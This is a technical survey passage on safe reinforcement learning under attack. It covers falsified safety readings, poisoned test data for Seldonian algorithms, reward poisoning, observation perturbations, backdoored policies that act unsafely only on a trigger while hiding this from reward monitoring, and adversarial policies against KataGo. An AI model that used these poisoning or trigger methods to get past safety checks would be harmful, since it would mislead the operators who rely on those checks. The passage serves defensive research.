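Suppose the warehouse robot has several speed settings, and a sensor reports how hard each trip jolts the load on a scale from 0 to 1. The average jolt at any setting the robot uses must not exceed 0.5. At the current setting the true average is 0.45, and engineers know that moving up one setting raises the average by at most 0.1.

The robot takes 1,000 readings at the current setting. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of readings from a fixed range is likely to stray from the truth. With 95% confidence, the true average is at most

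$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2\times 1{,}000}} \approx 0.039$$

above the measured one. If the measured average is 0.45, the robot calculates a worst case of 0.45 + 0.039 + 0.1 = 0.589 for the next setting and stays where it is.

Now suppose an attacker lowers the readings by an average of 0.089, or 89 in total. The worst case appears to be 0.361 + 0.039 + 0.1 = 0.5, so the robot moves up, where the true average may be 0.55. If the sensor recorded only whether a jolt occurred, the attacker would have to hide about 89 of 450 jolts.

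An attacker who can choose when to tamper doesn't need to change the readings by as much. Suppose the robot checks after every reading whether it can move up, and divides its 5% chance of error equally among the 1,000 checks. The intervals are then wider, and an attacker who waits until the end must change the readings by a total of about 120. But an attacker who reports 0 for the first 31 trips makes the robot move up immediately afterward, with a total change of only about 14. In SafeOpt, no later reading would remove the new setting from the safe set.

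These figures also depend on the fixed range from 0 to 1. A single huge outlier can badly distort a Gaussian process's predictions, so a safe-set method should at least reject readings that its sensor could not have produced.

### Restoring safety by waiting

The $C/n$ allowance that protects an optimistic learner also works here if the robot adds it to the upper end of the cost interval. With $C = 89$ and 1,000 readings, the allowance is 0.089, so the worst case for the next setting is again 0.589 and the robot stays at its current setting. The early attack also fails, because the allowance is nearly 3 after 31 readings. This protection holds even if the attacker sees every reading before deciding what to change.

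As with the third corridor, the allowance also delays safe moves. Suppose the true average at the current setting is 0.3, so the next setting costs at most 0.4 and the robot should move up. Ignoring chance variation in the measured average, the robot needs this many readings before it can do so:

| Situation | Readings needed |
|---|---|
| No allowance for tampering | 150 |
| Allowance for $C = 89$, nobody tampers | 1,338 |
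| Allowance for $C = 89$, attacker raises readings by 89 in total | 2,377 |

In the last row, the attacker keeps the robot slow by making its current setting look worse than it is. This doesn't breach the limit, but it could make the robot useless.

If the attacker can falsify a constant share of the readings, $C$ grows in proportion to $n$, so more data doesn't shrink the allowance. At 5%, the robot can move up after about 600 readings. At 10%, the allowance is always 0.1, which uses up all the room between the worst case of 0.4 and the limit of 0.5, so the robot never moves up. Smaller steps between settings would help, but the robot still couldn't certify a setting whose true average was within 0.1 of the limit.

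### What researchers have proved about false safety readings

As of December 2026, no published proof appears to show that a safe-set method stays within its limit in every round when someone falsifies the safety readings. The parts needed for one exist, since the interval by Bogunovic and colleagues remains valid under a known amount of tampering and SafeOpt's rule needs only valid intervals. But the proof would still have to show how far the safe set can grow with the wider intervals, and anyone using the method would need to know $C$.

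The closest published guarantee concerns a total budget. In *Corruption-Robust Sparse Linear Contextual Bandits with Knapsack Constraints*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) study a learner whose actions use up limited resources, and an attacker who falsifies both the rewards and the recorded resource use. For example, an expensive advertisement may repeatedly appear cheap, so the learner keeps buying it while the records still show enough money in the account.

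Before the recorded use can exceed the budget, the method switches permanently to an action that uses nothing. The true use equals the recorded use plus whatever the attacker has hidden, so if the budget is 1,000 and the attacker hides 50, the learner uses at most 1,050. This bound holds whether or not the learner knows the amount of tampering. An operator who knows that the attacker hides at most 50 can set the recorded budget to 950 and keep true use within 1,000.

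The learner can also keep its regret low if it has a valid bound $\Gamma$ on the tampering. Over $T$ rounds, its regret is of order $\sqrt T + \Gamma$ if its own choices produce sufficiently informative data, and $T^{2/3} + \Gamma T^{1/3}$ if it has to force itself to explore. With a million rounds and $\Gamma = 100$, these are 1,100 and 20,000, ignoring constants. Both results assume a weak adversary, which may know the whole history but must act before the learner makes its random choice.

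A total budget is easier to protect than a limit on every round, because the learner can track how much it has used and stop when the budget runs out. With a limit on every round, a single hidden breach is a failure that stopping afterwards can't undo.

### Why changing costs force a choice

Much of the theory on safety limits deals with an opponent who changes the true costs and lets the learner see them accurately. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, prove the impossibility result that underlies this work with a game that has two actions and two kinds of day. In warehouse terms, the robot chooses a quick or a slow route, and the opponent decides whether the day is quiet or busy:

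| | Quiet day | Busy day |
|---|---|---|
| Quick route | Reward 1, cost 1 below the limit | Reward 1, cost 1 above the limit |
| Slow route | Reward 0, cost 1 below the limit | Reward −1, cost 1 below the limit |

The average cost must not exceed the limit. If half the days are busy, the robot can take the quick route every day and earn 1 per day. If every day is busy, it can take the quick route only half the time, and it earns nothing on average.

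The opponent makes every day busy until the robot has taken the quick route on at most three quarters of the days so far. The robot must eventually cut back this far, because otherwise its average cost would stay above the limit. The opponent then makes the same number of days quiet. In hindsight, only half the days were busy, so the robot could have taken the quick route every day and stayed within the limit.

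For example, suppose the first 1,000 days are busy and the next 1,000 are quiet, and the robot takes the quick route on 750 of the busy days and all of the quiet ones. It earns 750 − 250 + 1,000 = 1,500, compared with a possible 2,000. The opponent can repeat this cycle forever. Mannor and colleagues show that the robot's average reward repeatedly falls to 7/8 or below at times when the best fixed policy would have averaged 1.

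The robot's caution was a mistake only because the days became quiet later. If they had stayed busy, the robot would have had to cut back to stay within the limit. It has to decide whether to cut back before it knows which will happen.

Mannor and colleagues also work out the most a learner can guarantee while respecting the limit in the long run. In this game, if a fraction $q$ of days are busy, the robot can guarantee an average reward of $1-q$. When half the days are busy, this is 0.5, half of what the best fixed policy earns.

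### Regret and violation when costs change a little

The impossibility result requires large changes, and the 2024 work by Stradi and colleagues shows that smaller changes do less damage. They measure the size of the changes with $C$. To compute it, they add up how far the average rewards lie from a fixed reference over all episodes, do the same for the average costs, and take the larger total. In the game with quiet and busy days, $C$ grows in proportion to the number of days. If $C$ grows more slowly, a learner can keep both its regret and its positive violation to the order of $\sqrt T + C$. The learner doesn't need to know $C$ in advance if some policy keeps costs strictly below the limit and the learner knows a lower bound on that margin.

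The algorithm widens its confidence intervals by $C/n$ and a smaller term, $C/T$. It assumes that each cost is at the low end of its interval, whereas SafeOpt assumes the high end. It then picks the policy with the highest possible reward, so it may break the limit while its intervals are wide. With a million episodes and $C = 100$, the bound allows about 1,100 units of violation, ignoring constants, and most of it may come early.

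Errors in $C$ affect the two types of learner in opposite ways. A SafeOpt-style learner that underestimates $C$ may enter an unsafe setting. If the optimistic learner underestimates $C$, its violation bound stays the same, but it may wrongly rule out the best permitted policy and lose more reward. If it overestimates $C$, it tries more policies whose safety is doubtful, and its violation bound increases.

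In February 2026, Stradi and colleagues improved these results for bandits. Their new $C$ counts only changes in the constraints, so rewards can change arbitrarily without weakening the bounds. If the learner sees the cost of every action after each round, both regret and positive violation are again of order $\sqrt T + C$.

The result is weaker under bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the cost of the action it took, so it may know little about actions the best policy would use. The algorithm therefore begins by trying all actions equally for about $T^\beta$ rounds, where the designer chooses $\beta$. Its positive violation is of order $T^{\max(1/2,\beta)} + C$ and its regret is of order $T^\beta + C\,T^{1-\beta}$. The table gives the values for a million rounds and $C = 100$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

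| Rounds of equal exploration | Positive violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 ($\beta = 1/2$) | 1,100 | 101,000 |
| 10,000 ($\beta = 2/3$) | 10,100 | 20,000 |

More exploration greatly reduces regret in this example but allows about nine times as much violation. On the third view, the designer should choose the first row, or reject both because neither stays within the limit in every round.

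### Meeting the limit in every episode

A learner can keep its expected cost within a limit in every episode if it starts with a policy whose expected cost is safely below that limit. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) gives the best possible regret for this approach, up to logarithmic factors. The result allows an adversary to change the losses in every episode but assumes that the costs follow a fixed, unknown distribution.

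The basic method mixes a new policy with the safe one. Suppose the limit is $b$, the safe policy costs at most $c_0$, and the learner's upper estimate for the new policy is $w > b$. At the start of each episode, the learner chooses the safe policy with probability

$$\lambda = \frac{w-b}{w-c_0}$$

and otherwise follows the new one. Its expected cost is then at most $b$. In the earlier example of the third corridor, $b = 0.05$, $c_0 = 0$ and $w = 1$, so $\lambda$ is 0.95 and the robot tries the new corridor on one trip in twenty. Once the upper estimate falls to 0.1, it can do so on every second trip.

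This is slow if the safe policy has only a small margin below the limit. Let $d$ be that margin and $\rho$ the largest margin any policy could have. Zuo and Stradi's algorithm first searches for a policy with a margin of at least $\rho/2$, staying within the limit throughout the search, and then uses that policy as its new baseline. Its regret is of order

$$\frac{\sqrt T}{\rho}+\frac{1}{d\rho}$$

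With $d = 0.01$, $\rho = 0.25$ and a million episodes, this is 4,400. If the learner kept using its original baseline, the bound would be $\sqrt T/d$, or 100,000. Zuo and Stradi also prove that no safe learner can achieve a better dependence on $T$, $d$ and $\rho$, apart from logarithmic factors.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) points out that guarantees of zero violation generally rely on a known margin and on a bound on the harm in any one step. When a learner mixes policies, it can't give any probability to one that might exceed the limit unless it has a margin, and even a tiny probability might be too high if a single step could cause unlimited harm.

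### What carries over when only the reading is false

To apply the results on changing costs to tampering, suppose the true costs stay fixed and an attacker makes the policy in round $t$ appear cheaper by $h_t$. The true excess over the limit in that round is at most the reported excess plus $h_t$. If the attacker can hide at most $C$ in total, then

$$\text{true positive violation} \le \text{reported positive violation} + C$$

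The 2024 algorithm can treat the false costs as real costs that change. If the attacker prepares the false costs before the learner picks its policy, and $C$ counts the changes prepared for every state and action, the theorem limits the reported violation to the order of $\sqrt T + C$. The true violation is therefore of the same order. The regret bound also holds when the learner knows $C$, because the learner's widened intervals still contain the true costs and so don't wrongly rule out the best permitted policy.

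Zuo and Stradi's guarantee does not hold under tampering unless the robot adjusts its cost estimates. Suppose the narrow corridor causes scrapes on 10% of trips and the attacker hides every second one. The robot's estimate eventually approaches the permitted 5%, so the robot takes the narrow corridor almost every time and exceeds the limit by an average of almost 0.05 scrapes per trip. If the robot adds $C/n$ to its estimate of each cost, as in the speed example, the estimate is again a valid upper bound and the mixing rule keeps expected cost within the limit. The robot then needs more trips before it can use the new corridor freely.

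Mannor and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't apply directly, because the opponent in their game wins by changing which policy is best. With fixed true costs, the best permitted policy stays the same. But an attacker with an unlimited budget creates a similar dilemma. The robot sees a scrape rate of 5% in the narrow corridor and can't tell which of two worlds it is in:

| Robot's policy | True rate 5%, honest sensor | True rate 10%, half the scrapes hidden |
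|---|---|---|
| Always take the narrow corridor | No loss | 0.05 over the limit on each trip |
| Take it on half the trips | Loses 0.2 in reward per trip | Within the limit, no regret |

On the third view, the robot should take the narrow corridor only half the time and accept that it may lose reward. Even this is safe only because the robot knows the attacker hides at most half the scrapes.

### Testing a policy before it acts

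Another way to protect every round is to test each new policy before deploying it. Seldonian algorithms do this with data from the policy already in use. They adopt a new policy only if the test gives enough confidence that it performs at least as well as the current one. A designer can define performance to include safety.

In *Security Analysis of Safe and Seldonian Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), Ozisik and Thomas examined how such a test behaves when someone adds fabricated data. The data consist of trajectories, which record the states, actions and rewards of an episode. Each trajectory has a total reward, or return, between 0 and 1.

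Because the current policy $\pi_b$ produced the data, the test has to estimate how the new policy $\pi_e$ would have done. It uses importance sampling, which gives more weight to trajectories that the new policy would produce more often. The weight of trajectory $i$ is

$$w_i=\prod_t \frac{\pi_e(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Suppose the new policy takes an action 90% of the time in some state and the current policy takes it 10% of the time. One such step multiplies the weight by 9, and five in a row multiply it by 59,049.

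The test averages the weighted returns and subtracts a margin for chance. With $n$ trajectories, a permitted error probability $\delta$ and a largest possible weight $i^*$, the margin is

$$i^*\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The policy passes if the result is at least the current policy's performance, $J(\pi_b)$. With untampered data, a policy worse than the current one passes with probability less than $\delta$.

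Ozisik and Thomas consider an attacker who knows both policies, the test and all the genuine data, and who can add $k$ fabricated trajectories. The best attack is to add $k$ copies of a trajectory with the largest possible weight and a return of 1. The tester doesn't know how the environment works, so it can't tell these fakes from rare but genuine events.

They call a test α-secure if, whatever the attacker adds, a worse policy still has a probability below $\delta$ of passing when the required performance is $J(\pi_b)+\alpha$. A smaller $\alpha$ means a more secure test, because the tester has to raise the standard less to make up for the fakes. For ordinary importance sampling, the test is secure if $\alpha$ is at least

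$$i^*\left(\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}+\frac{k}{n+k}\right)$$

The first two terms show how much the margin shrinks because there appear to be more data. The third is the most the fake readings can add to the average.

### One fake or forty-nine

The experiments used 1,500 genuine trajectories and two tasks. In the first, an agent crosses a three-by-three grid to reach a goal. The current policy scores about 0.797 and the new one about 0.728. In the second, policies set the parameters that determine insulin doses before meals, using a type 1 diabetes simulator approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. The current policy scores about 0.218 and the new one about 0.145. The new policy scores lower in both tasks, so the test should reject it.

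The attacker needed 49 fakes, or 3.2% of the enlarged dataset, to get the worse policy approved under ordinary importance sampling, but only one under weighted importance sampling, a common variant. These numbers were the same in both tasks. Averaged over 750 trials, the chance of approval jumped from about 0% to about 100% once the attacker had added that many fakes.

The figure of 49 follows almost entirely from the size of the dataset. When $i^*$ is large, the genuine returns hardly matter, and the policy passes once the fakes' contribution exceeds the margin:

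$$\frac{k}{n+k} > \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2(n+k)}}$$

The largest weight cancels out. With $n = 1{,}500$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the left side is 0.0310 for 48 fakes and 0.0316 for 49, while the right side is 0.0311 in both cases.

The test withstands 48 fakes mainly because it is extremely cautious. If the largest weight is 1,000, the margin for 1,500 trajectories is about 32, while true performance lies between 0 and 1. With a margin that large, the test would also reject almost every good policy.

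Weighted importance sampling reduces this problem by dividing each weight by the sum of all the weights, so the estimate stays between 0 and 1. But a single huge weight can still dominate the sum. Suppose the genuine weights in the grid task add up to 1,500 and the attacker adds a trajectory with a weight of 59,049 and a return of 1. The fake trajectory then accounts for 97.5% of the total weight, and the estimate rises from 0.728 to about 0.99. Even with a margin of about 0.03 subtracted, the estimate is high enough for the policy to pass easily.

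Ozisik and Thomas warn against concluding that the ordinary version is safer. The weighted version is more accurate on genuine data, so its estimate starts closer to the threshold. An accident could do the same damage as the 49 fakes, which they compare to a morning's data from an insulin pump with the wrong settings.

### Limiting what each trajectory can do

Their defence, Panacea, caps every weight at a value $c$. The tester specifies the desired $\alpha$ and the number of fakes $k$, and Panacea calculates $c$. For ordinary importance sampling, it divides $\alpha$ by the expression in brackets in the security formula. With 49 fakes among 1,549 trajectories and $\alpha = 0.1$, the cap is about 3.1, so no trajectory counts more than about three times.

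The table shows how many fakes it took to get the worse policy approved, for a few values of $\alpha$.

| Test | Diabetes | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no cap | 49 | 49 |
| Ordinary, $\alpha = 0.1$ | None succeeded | None succeeded |
| Ordinary, $\alpha = 1$ | 53 | 55 |
| Ordinary, $\alpha = 5$ | 49 | 50 |
| Weighted, no cap | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted, $\alpha = 0.01$ | 65 | None succeeded |
| Weighted, $\alpha = 1$ | 1 | None succeeded |

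A strict setting protects much better but makes the test more likely to reject a good policy and keep the current one. A loose setting may have no effect, because the cap is too high to change any weights.

The main weakness is that the tester has to know how many fakes to expect. In the experiments, Panacea received the exact number. Suppose a tester prepares for five fakes with $\alpha = 0.1$, which sets the cap at about 30, but the attacker adds 49. By the same formula, the fakes can raise the result by up to 0.95 instead of 0.1. On a scale from 0 to 1, that leaves hardly any protection. Ozisik and Thomas suggest estimating the number from known error rates in data processing. This makes sense for accidents, but an attacker can add more fakes than that estimate.

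### Calibration against a safe policy

Conformal methods use past errors to set the level of caution, with few assumptions about the form of the reward or cost. In *Conformal Policy Control*, Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026) combine a safe policy with a more ambitious, untested one. They cap the ratio between the combined policy's probability of taking an action and the safe policy's. The method uses records of the safe policy's actions and violations to find the highest cap that keeps expected loss within the user's tolerance.

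The method worked in tests on medical question answering and the design of biological molecules, among other tasks. A moderate risk limit sometimes even improved the search for better molecules, because the learner wasted fewer trials on designs that couldn't work. The guarantee requires bounded losses, an environment that doesn't change, and genuine calibration records.

The cap on the ratio limits the effect of a false record much as Panacea's cap on weights does. Suppose there are 1,000 records, the new policy may take any action up to five times as often as the safe one, and an attacker hides ten violations. Each hidden violation can lower the estimated risk by about 0.5 percentage points, so all ten can lower it by about 5 points. If the user's tolerance is 5%, the true risk could be about 10%. A lower cap therefore also gives some protection against tampering, but the method doesn't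 calculate how much protection the user needs.

A different approach, from *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023), modifies SafeOpt so that it becomes more conservative during operation when violations are too frequent. The method guarantees that the share of unsafe trials stays at or below a chosen rate if the safety readings are exact, but only with a certain probability if they are noisy.

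An attacker who hides violations prevents the method from becoming more cautious, so the true violation rate can rise above the limit while the observed rate stays within it. Suppose the user allows a 1% violation rate over 1,000 trials, and an attacker hides 30 violations without creating false alarms. The method could record only ten violations when there were actually 40, a true rate of 4%. As with the resource budget, the number of violations above the limit is at most the number hidden.

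*Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen, 2026) extends this approach to safety relative to an existing treatment. In a clinical trial, for instance, a new drug should not leave patients much worse off than standard care would have. Nobody can observe how a patient on the new drug would have done under standard care, so the method uses data from earlier patients to estimate an upper limit for that outcome.

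For this to work, the earlier patients must be comparable to the new ones, or the researchers must correct for the differences by reweighting the data. If the trial moves to a hospital with older patients, for example, they give more weight to older patients in the original data. Reweighting doesn't help if someone has falsified the outcomes. An attacker who makes standard care look worse lowers the standard the new drug has to meet, even if every reading from the trial itself is accurate.

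### Policies that are unsafe only on a signal

An attacker who controls training can also produce an unsafe policy that passes tests nobody has tampered with. *PNAct* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors of this kind in safe RL. It considers a user who pays someone else to train a policy or downloads a trained one. The policy normally stays within its cost limit, but it takes unsafe actions when it observes a particular pattern, called the trigger.

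Earlier backdoor attacks on RL mostly reduced the agent's reward, which might alert its owner. Guo and colleagues designed an attack that raises the safety cost but leaves the reward intact, so an owner who monitors only the reward would have no reason to suspect it. The attack worked in simulated tasks with safety limits.

A Seldonian test or a conformal calibration estimates a policy's risk under the conditions in its data. If the trigger never appears in that data, the estimate can be accurate for those conditions and still miss the danger. More data from ordinary operation doesn't solve this problem. A limit that checks each action as it happens could stop the harm, provided the check doesn't rely on the observations that contain the trigger.

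## Planning against the worst opponent

Safety limits protect a learner only if someone has bounded the tampering in advance. On the fourth view, designers instead describe the set of opponents the learner might face, and the learner picks the policy with the best worst-case result against them. No opponent in the set can then push the result below that worst case.

For example, suppose an opponent can put a crate in one of the two corridors before each trip. A crate cuts the narrow corridor's reward from 1 to 0 and the wide one's from 0.6 to 0.4. If the robot always takes the wide corridor, its worst average reward is 0.4. If it instead takes the narrow corridor with probability 1/6 on each trip, it averages 0.5 wherever the crate is. No other policy has a better worst case. But if the opponent could place the crate after seeing which way the robot turned, the robot could guarantee only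 0.4.

### Adding a safety limit

With a safety limit, the learner has to plan for two worst cases:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu}\ V_r(\pi,\nu)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\nu}\ V_c(\pi,\nu)\le b$$

Here $\pi$ is the learner's policy and $\nu$ is the opponent's. The learner picks the policy with the highest guaranteed reward among those whose expected cost is at most $b$ against every opponent.

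*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* (Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh, 2026) studies this problem when the learner doesn't know how the world responds to the two players' actions. Its example is a self-driving car merging into a busy lane. An aggressive merge may provoke another driver to block it, while a hesitant one may encourage others to speed up and close the gap. A fixed range of random disturbances doesn't capture this, because the other drivers react to the car's policy.

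The opponent that lowers reward the most may not be the one that raises cost the most. Suppose the warehouse robot follows a fixed policy, and an opponent can either block its path with a crate or spill oil on the floor. The crate lowers the average reward to 0.4 but causes no scrapes. The oil leaves the reward at 0.9 but causes 0.1 scrapes per trip, twice the limit of 0.05.

This creates a problem for the Lagrangian method, the usual way to solve a constrained MDP. The method combines reward and cost into a single score, $V_r + \lambda(b - V_c)$, and raises the weight $\lambda$ when the cost is over the limit $b$ and lowers it when the cost is under. Suppose $\lambda$ is 4 and the robot trains against an opponent that minimises this score. The score is 0.4 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.6 with the crate and 0.9 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.7 with the oil, so the opponent chooses the crate. The robot sees no scrapes,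 so the method lowers $\lambda$. This makes the crate more attractive to the opponent, so the robot never trains against oil.

Ganguly and colleagues instead use a score that gives no credit for staying under the limit:

$$V_r - \lambda\max(0,\ V_c - b)$$

They fix $\lambda$ at a high value. With $\lambda = 30$, the crate gives 0.4 and the oil gives 0.9 − 30 × 0.05 = −0.6, so the opponent chooses oil and the robot learns that its policy is unsafe. If no opponent can break the limit, the penalty is always zero and the opponent minimises reward. Very small violations may still go unnoticed. If the oil exceeded the limit by only 0.01, it would give 0.9 − 30 × 0.01 = 0.6, and the opponent would go back to the crate.

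### Learning with an optimistic and a pessimistic model

Their algorithm, RHC-UCRL (Robust Hallucinated Constrained Upper-Confidence RL), estimates how the world responds to both players and how uncertain each estimate is. "Hallucinated" refers to transitions that the learner has not observed but that its data allow. Each episode has three steps:

1. The learner picks its own policy using an optimistic model, in which every uncertain transition turns out as well as the data allow. It still assumes that the opponent will respond as harmfully as possible.
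2. It then picks the opponent's policy using a pessimistic model, in which uncertain transitions turn out as badly as possible.
3. It plays the two policies against each other and uses the results to update its estimates.

The gap between the two models narrows as the learner gathers data, which is what limits its regret.

Ganguly and colleagues prove that over $T$ episodes of $H$ steps, both regret and positive violation grow at a rate that includes the factor

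$$(L\beta_T)^H H^{1.5}\sqrt{T\,\Gamma_T}$$

where $L$ reflects how sharply the world and the policies respond to small changes, $\beta_T$ sets the width of the confidence intervals, and $\Gamma_T$ measures how hard the world is to learn. Both bounds are sublinear if $\beta_T^H\sqrt{\Gamma_T}$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt T$. The dependence on episode length is severe. If $L\beta_T$ is 2, the first factor is about a thousand for 10 steps and about a million for 20.

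The experiments tested RHC-UCRL on two standard simulated tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and keeping a pendulum upright, while an adversary disturbed the motion. On the cart task, RHC-UCRL stayed below the cost limit of 30 and reached a reward close to 500. An earlier version without a safety constraint reached a slightly lower reward and consistently exceeded the limit after about 1,000 episodes. On the pendulum task, the earlier version reached a higher reward than RHC-UCRL but remained unsafe.

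This guarantee covers hostile dynamics but not poisoned feedback. The learner knows the reward and cost functions from the start, so nobody can mislead it about whether a scrape has happened or whether it is bad. The learner also chooses the opponent's policy during training, which is possible in a simulator or on a test site but not against a real attacker. The violation bound covers only violations against the opponents the learner chose, and a real attacker may behave differently. Regret is measured against the policy with the best worst case, so the impossibility result of Mannor and colleagues, which uses the best policy in hindsight, doesn't apply.

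### Working back from poisoned rewards

The same approach can deal with false rewards if the learner treats the true rewards as unknown and plans for the worst case. Everitt and colleagues' mirror worlds show that this cannot work if every reward function is possible. Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, narrow the possibilities by assuming that the attacker makes the smallest change to the rewards, measured by the sum of squares, that puts its target policy ahead of every other policy by a margin $\epsilon$.

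In the two-corridor example without crates or a cost limit, suppose the attacker wants the robot in the wide corridor and uses a margin of 0.1. The smallest change that achieves this is to raise the wide corridor's reward from 0.6 to 0.85 and lower the narrow one's from 1 to 0.75.

The robot knows that an economical attacker stops as soon as it reaches its margin. A gap of exactly 0.1 is therefore suspicious. If there were a third corridor with a reading of 0.3, the robot could conclude that the attacker had left it alone, since lowering it further would have been a waste. In general, the true rewards must have the form

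$$R = \hat R + \sum_{(s,a)} \alpha_{s,a}\left(\psi^{\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}} - \psi^{\pi_\dagger}\right),\qquad \alpha_{s,a}\ge 0$$

where $\hat R$ is the poisoned reward function, $\pi_\dagger$ is the target policy, and $\pi_\dagger\{s;a\}$ is the same policy with one action changed. The vector $\psi$ lists how much of its time a policy spends on each state and action, with later steps counting less. The sum includes only alternatives that trail the target by exactly $\epsilon$.

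This means that the true reward is $0.85-\alpha$ for the wide corridor and $0.75+\alpha$ for the narrow one, for some unknown $\alpha \ge 0$. If the robot took the wide corridor more often than the narrow one, a large $\alpha$ could make its average reward arbitrarily low. It therefore takes each corridor half the time and earns an average of 0.8 whatever $\alpha$ is. It would earn 0.6 without the defence, and 1 if it knew the true rewards.

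Banihashem and colleagues show that a linear program finds this policy in larger tasks, and that the policy's true score is at least as high as its score under the poisoned rewards. In a chain of four states, the best policy had a true score of 0.34, the attacker's target −0.42 and the defence 0.03. But the defence isn't guaranteed to beat the target policy, and in some tasks it can do worse.

The learner needs an upper bound on the attacker's margin, though not its exact value. If the robot assumes a margin of at most 0.2 and the attacker uses 0.3, the readings become 0.95 and 0.65. The robot then treats the gap as genuine and takes the wide corridor every time. Banihashem and colleagues prove that, in general, the defence returns exactly the target policy once the attacker's margin exceeds the assumed bound. An attacker who knows the bound can exploit this by making a somewhat larger change.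 Banihashem and colleagues leave the resulting game between attacker and defender for future work.

If the bound is too high, the robot may treat untampered rewards as suspect. If 0.85 and 0.75 were the true values, splitting its trips would lower its average reward by 0.05 per trip. The defence also assumes that the learner receives a complete reward function and already knows the transitions, so it doesn't cover the exploration needed to learn them.

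### Why safe policies are easy to push over the limit

An attacker can also falsify the agent's observations and leave the rewards alone. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) studies such attacks on trained policies in constrained MDPs. The attacker can shift each observation by a small amount, while the true state, reward and cost stay as they are.

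They call a policy tempting if it earns more than the best safe policy. Every tempting policy breaks the limit, since no safe policy can earn more than the best safe one. They also prove that when tempting policies exist, the best safe policy has an expected cost exactly at the limit. If its expected cost were lower, the agent could earn more by sometimes following a tempting policy. For example, the warehouse robot's best safe policy is already at the limit, so any false observation that sends the robot down the narrow corridor more often pushes its expected cost over the limit.

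An attacker can therefore cause harm by making the agent earn more reward. If the robot mistakes one corridor for the other and takes the narrow one every time, its average reward rises from 0.8 to 1 and its scrape rate doubles. Monitoring the reward alone would not reveal this harm, just as it would not reveal a backdoored policy.

Liu and colleagues tested this on simulated cars, drones and four-legged robots. In the Run tasks, the robots had to move fast without crossing boundaries or exceeding a speed limit. In the Circle tasks, they earned rewards for following a circle that was partly outside the safe area. One attack chose false observations to maximise cost, and another chose them to maximise reward.

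On the car's Run task, the reward-maximising attack raised the average reward from 561 to 625 and the cost from 0.16 to 184. An attack adapted from ordinary RL tries to change the agent's actions as much as possible in risky states, but it raised the cost only to 3.7. For the four-legged robot, the reward-maximising attack produced a cost of 121, compared with 66 for the cost-maximising attack. The reward-maximising attack was easier to notice in the Circle task, where the car's reward fell from 447 to 296 while its cost rose to 89.

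The defence was to train the agents under attack. If a policy stays within the limit under the attack that raises cost the most, it will stay within the limit under every other attack of the same size. In practice, the attacks only approximate the worst case, because they rely on learned estimates of future reward and cost. The table compares ordinary safe RL with training against the reward-maximising attack.

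| Task | Reward without attack, ordinary | Reward without attack, defended | Cost under attack, ordinary | Cost under attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Run | 561 | 498 | 184 | 0.04 |
| Drone, Run | 346 | 226 | 79 | 6.6 |
| Four-legged robot, Run | 703 | 596 | 121 | 1.6 |
| Car, Circle | 447 | 275 | 89 | 1.7 |
| Drone, Circle | 707 | 358 | 20 | 2.4 |
| Four-legged robot, Circle | 187 | 123 | 81 | 3.0 |

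Training under attack greatly reduced the cost in every task, but it also reduced the reward without an attack by 11% to 49%.

### False observations that drift

Liu and colleagues' attacker chooses each false observation separately. *TCRL* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker whose false observations drift over time. Each shift can differ from the previous one by only a limited amount, but that limit grows as the shifts accumulate. For the warehouse robot, the wall might appear a centimetre further away at first, then two centimetres, then four.

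The TCRL defence has two parts. The first is a network that estimates the highest future cost an attacker could cause, based on all the actions the policy might take if its observation changed within the allowed range. This avoids training an attacker. The second discourages rewards that follow a predictable pattern over time, because an attacker might use the pattern to plan its next moves.

The tests used ball and car robots in Run and Circle tasks. The four attacks were random noise, one that changed the agent's actions as much as possible, one that maximised cost, and a new drifting attack designed to raise cost and lower reward together. The table shows the average cost under the last two.

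| Task | Drifting attack: trained against maximum cost | Drifting attack: TCRL | Maximum-cost attack: trained against maximum cost | Maximum-cost attack: TCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, Circle | 25.3 | 3.8 | 8.6 | 15.6 |
| Ball, Run | 29.3 | 1.6 | 4.6 | 6.6 |
| Car, Circle | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| Car, Run | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Each defence did best against the kind of attack it was designed for. Xu and colleagues did not test the reward-maximising attack, which had often been the most harmful in the earlier experiments. The drifting attack may also have been far from the worst possible. Although this attack was meant to lower reward, TCRL earned more under it than without an attack in all four tasks. In the car's Run task, for example, TCRL earned 900 instead of 760. Xu and colleagues credit the defence for this, but a stronger attacker would at least have avoided raising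 TCRL's reward.

### When someone trains a new attacker

A defence that works against familiar attacks may fail against an attacker trained specifically to beat it. The board game Go is a good test of this because the rules are fixed, the opponent can only make legal moves, and the best programs are far stronger than any human. These programs learn mainly by playing against themselves. In theory, an ideal version of this training leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit, which is what the fourth view requires.

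Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacker against KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could check how that copy would respond to any position. It learned to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which it then captured. It won 97% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a superhuman level, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million. Training the attacker took about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The attacker lost to human amateurs, which shows that it beat KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness.

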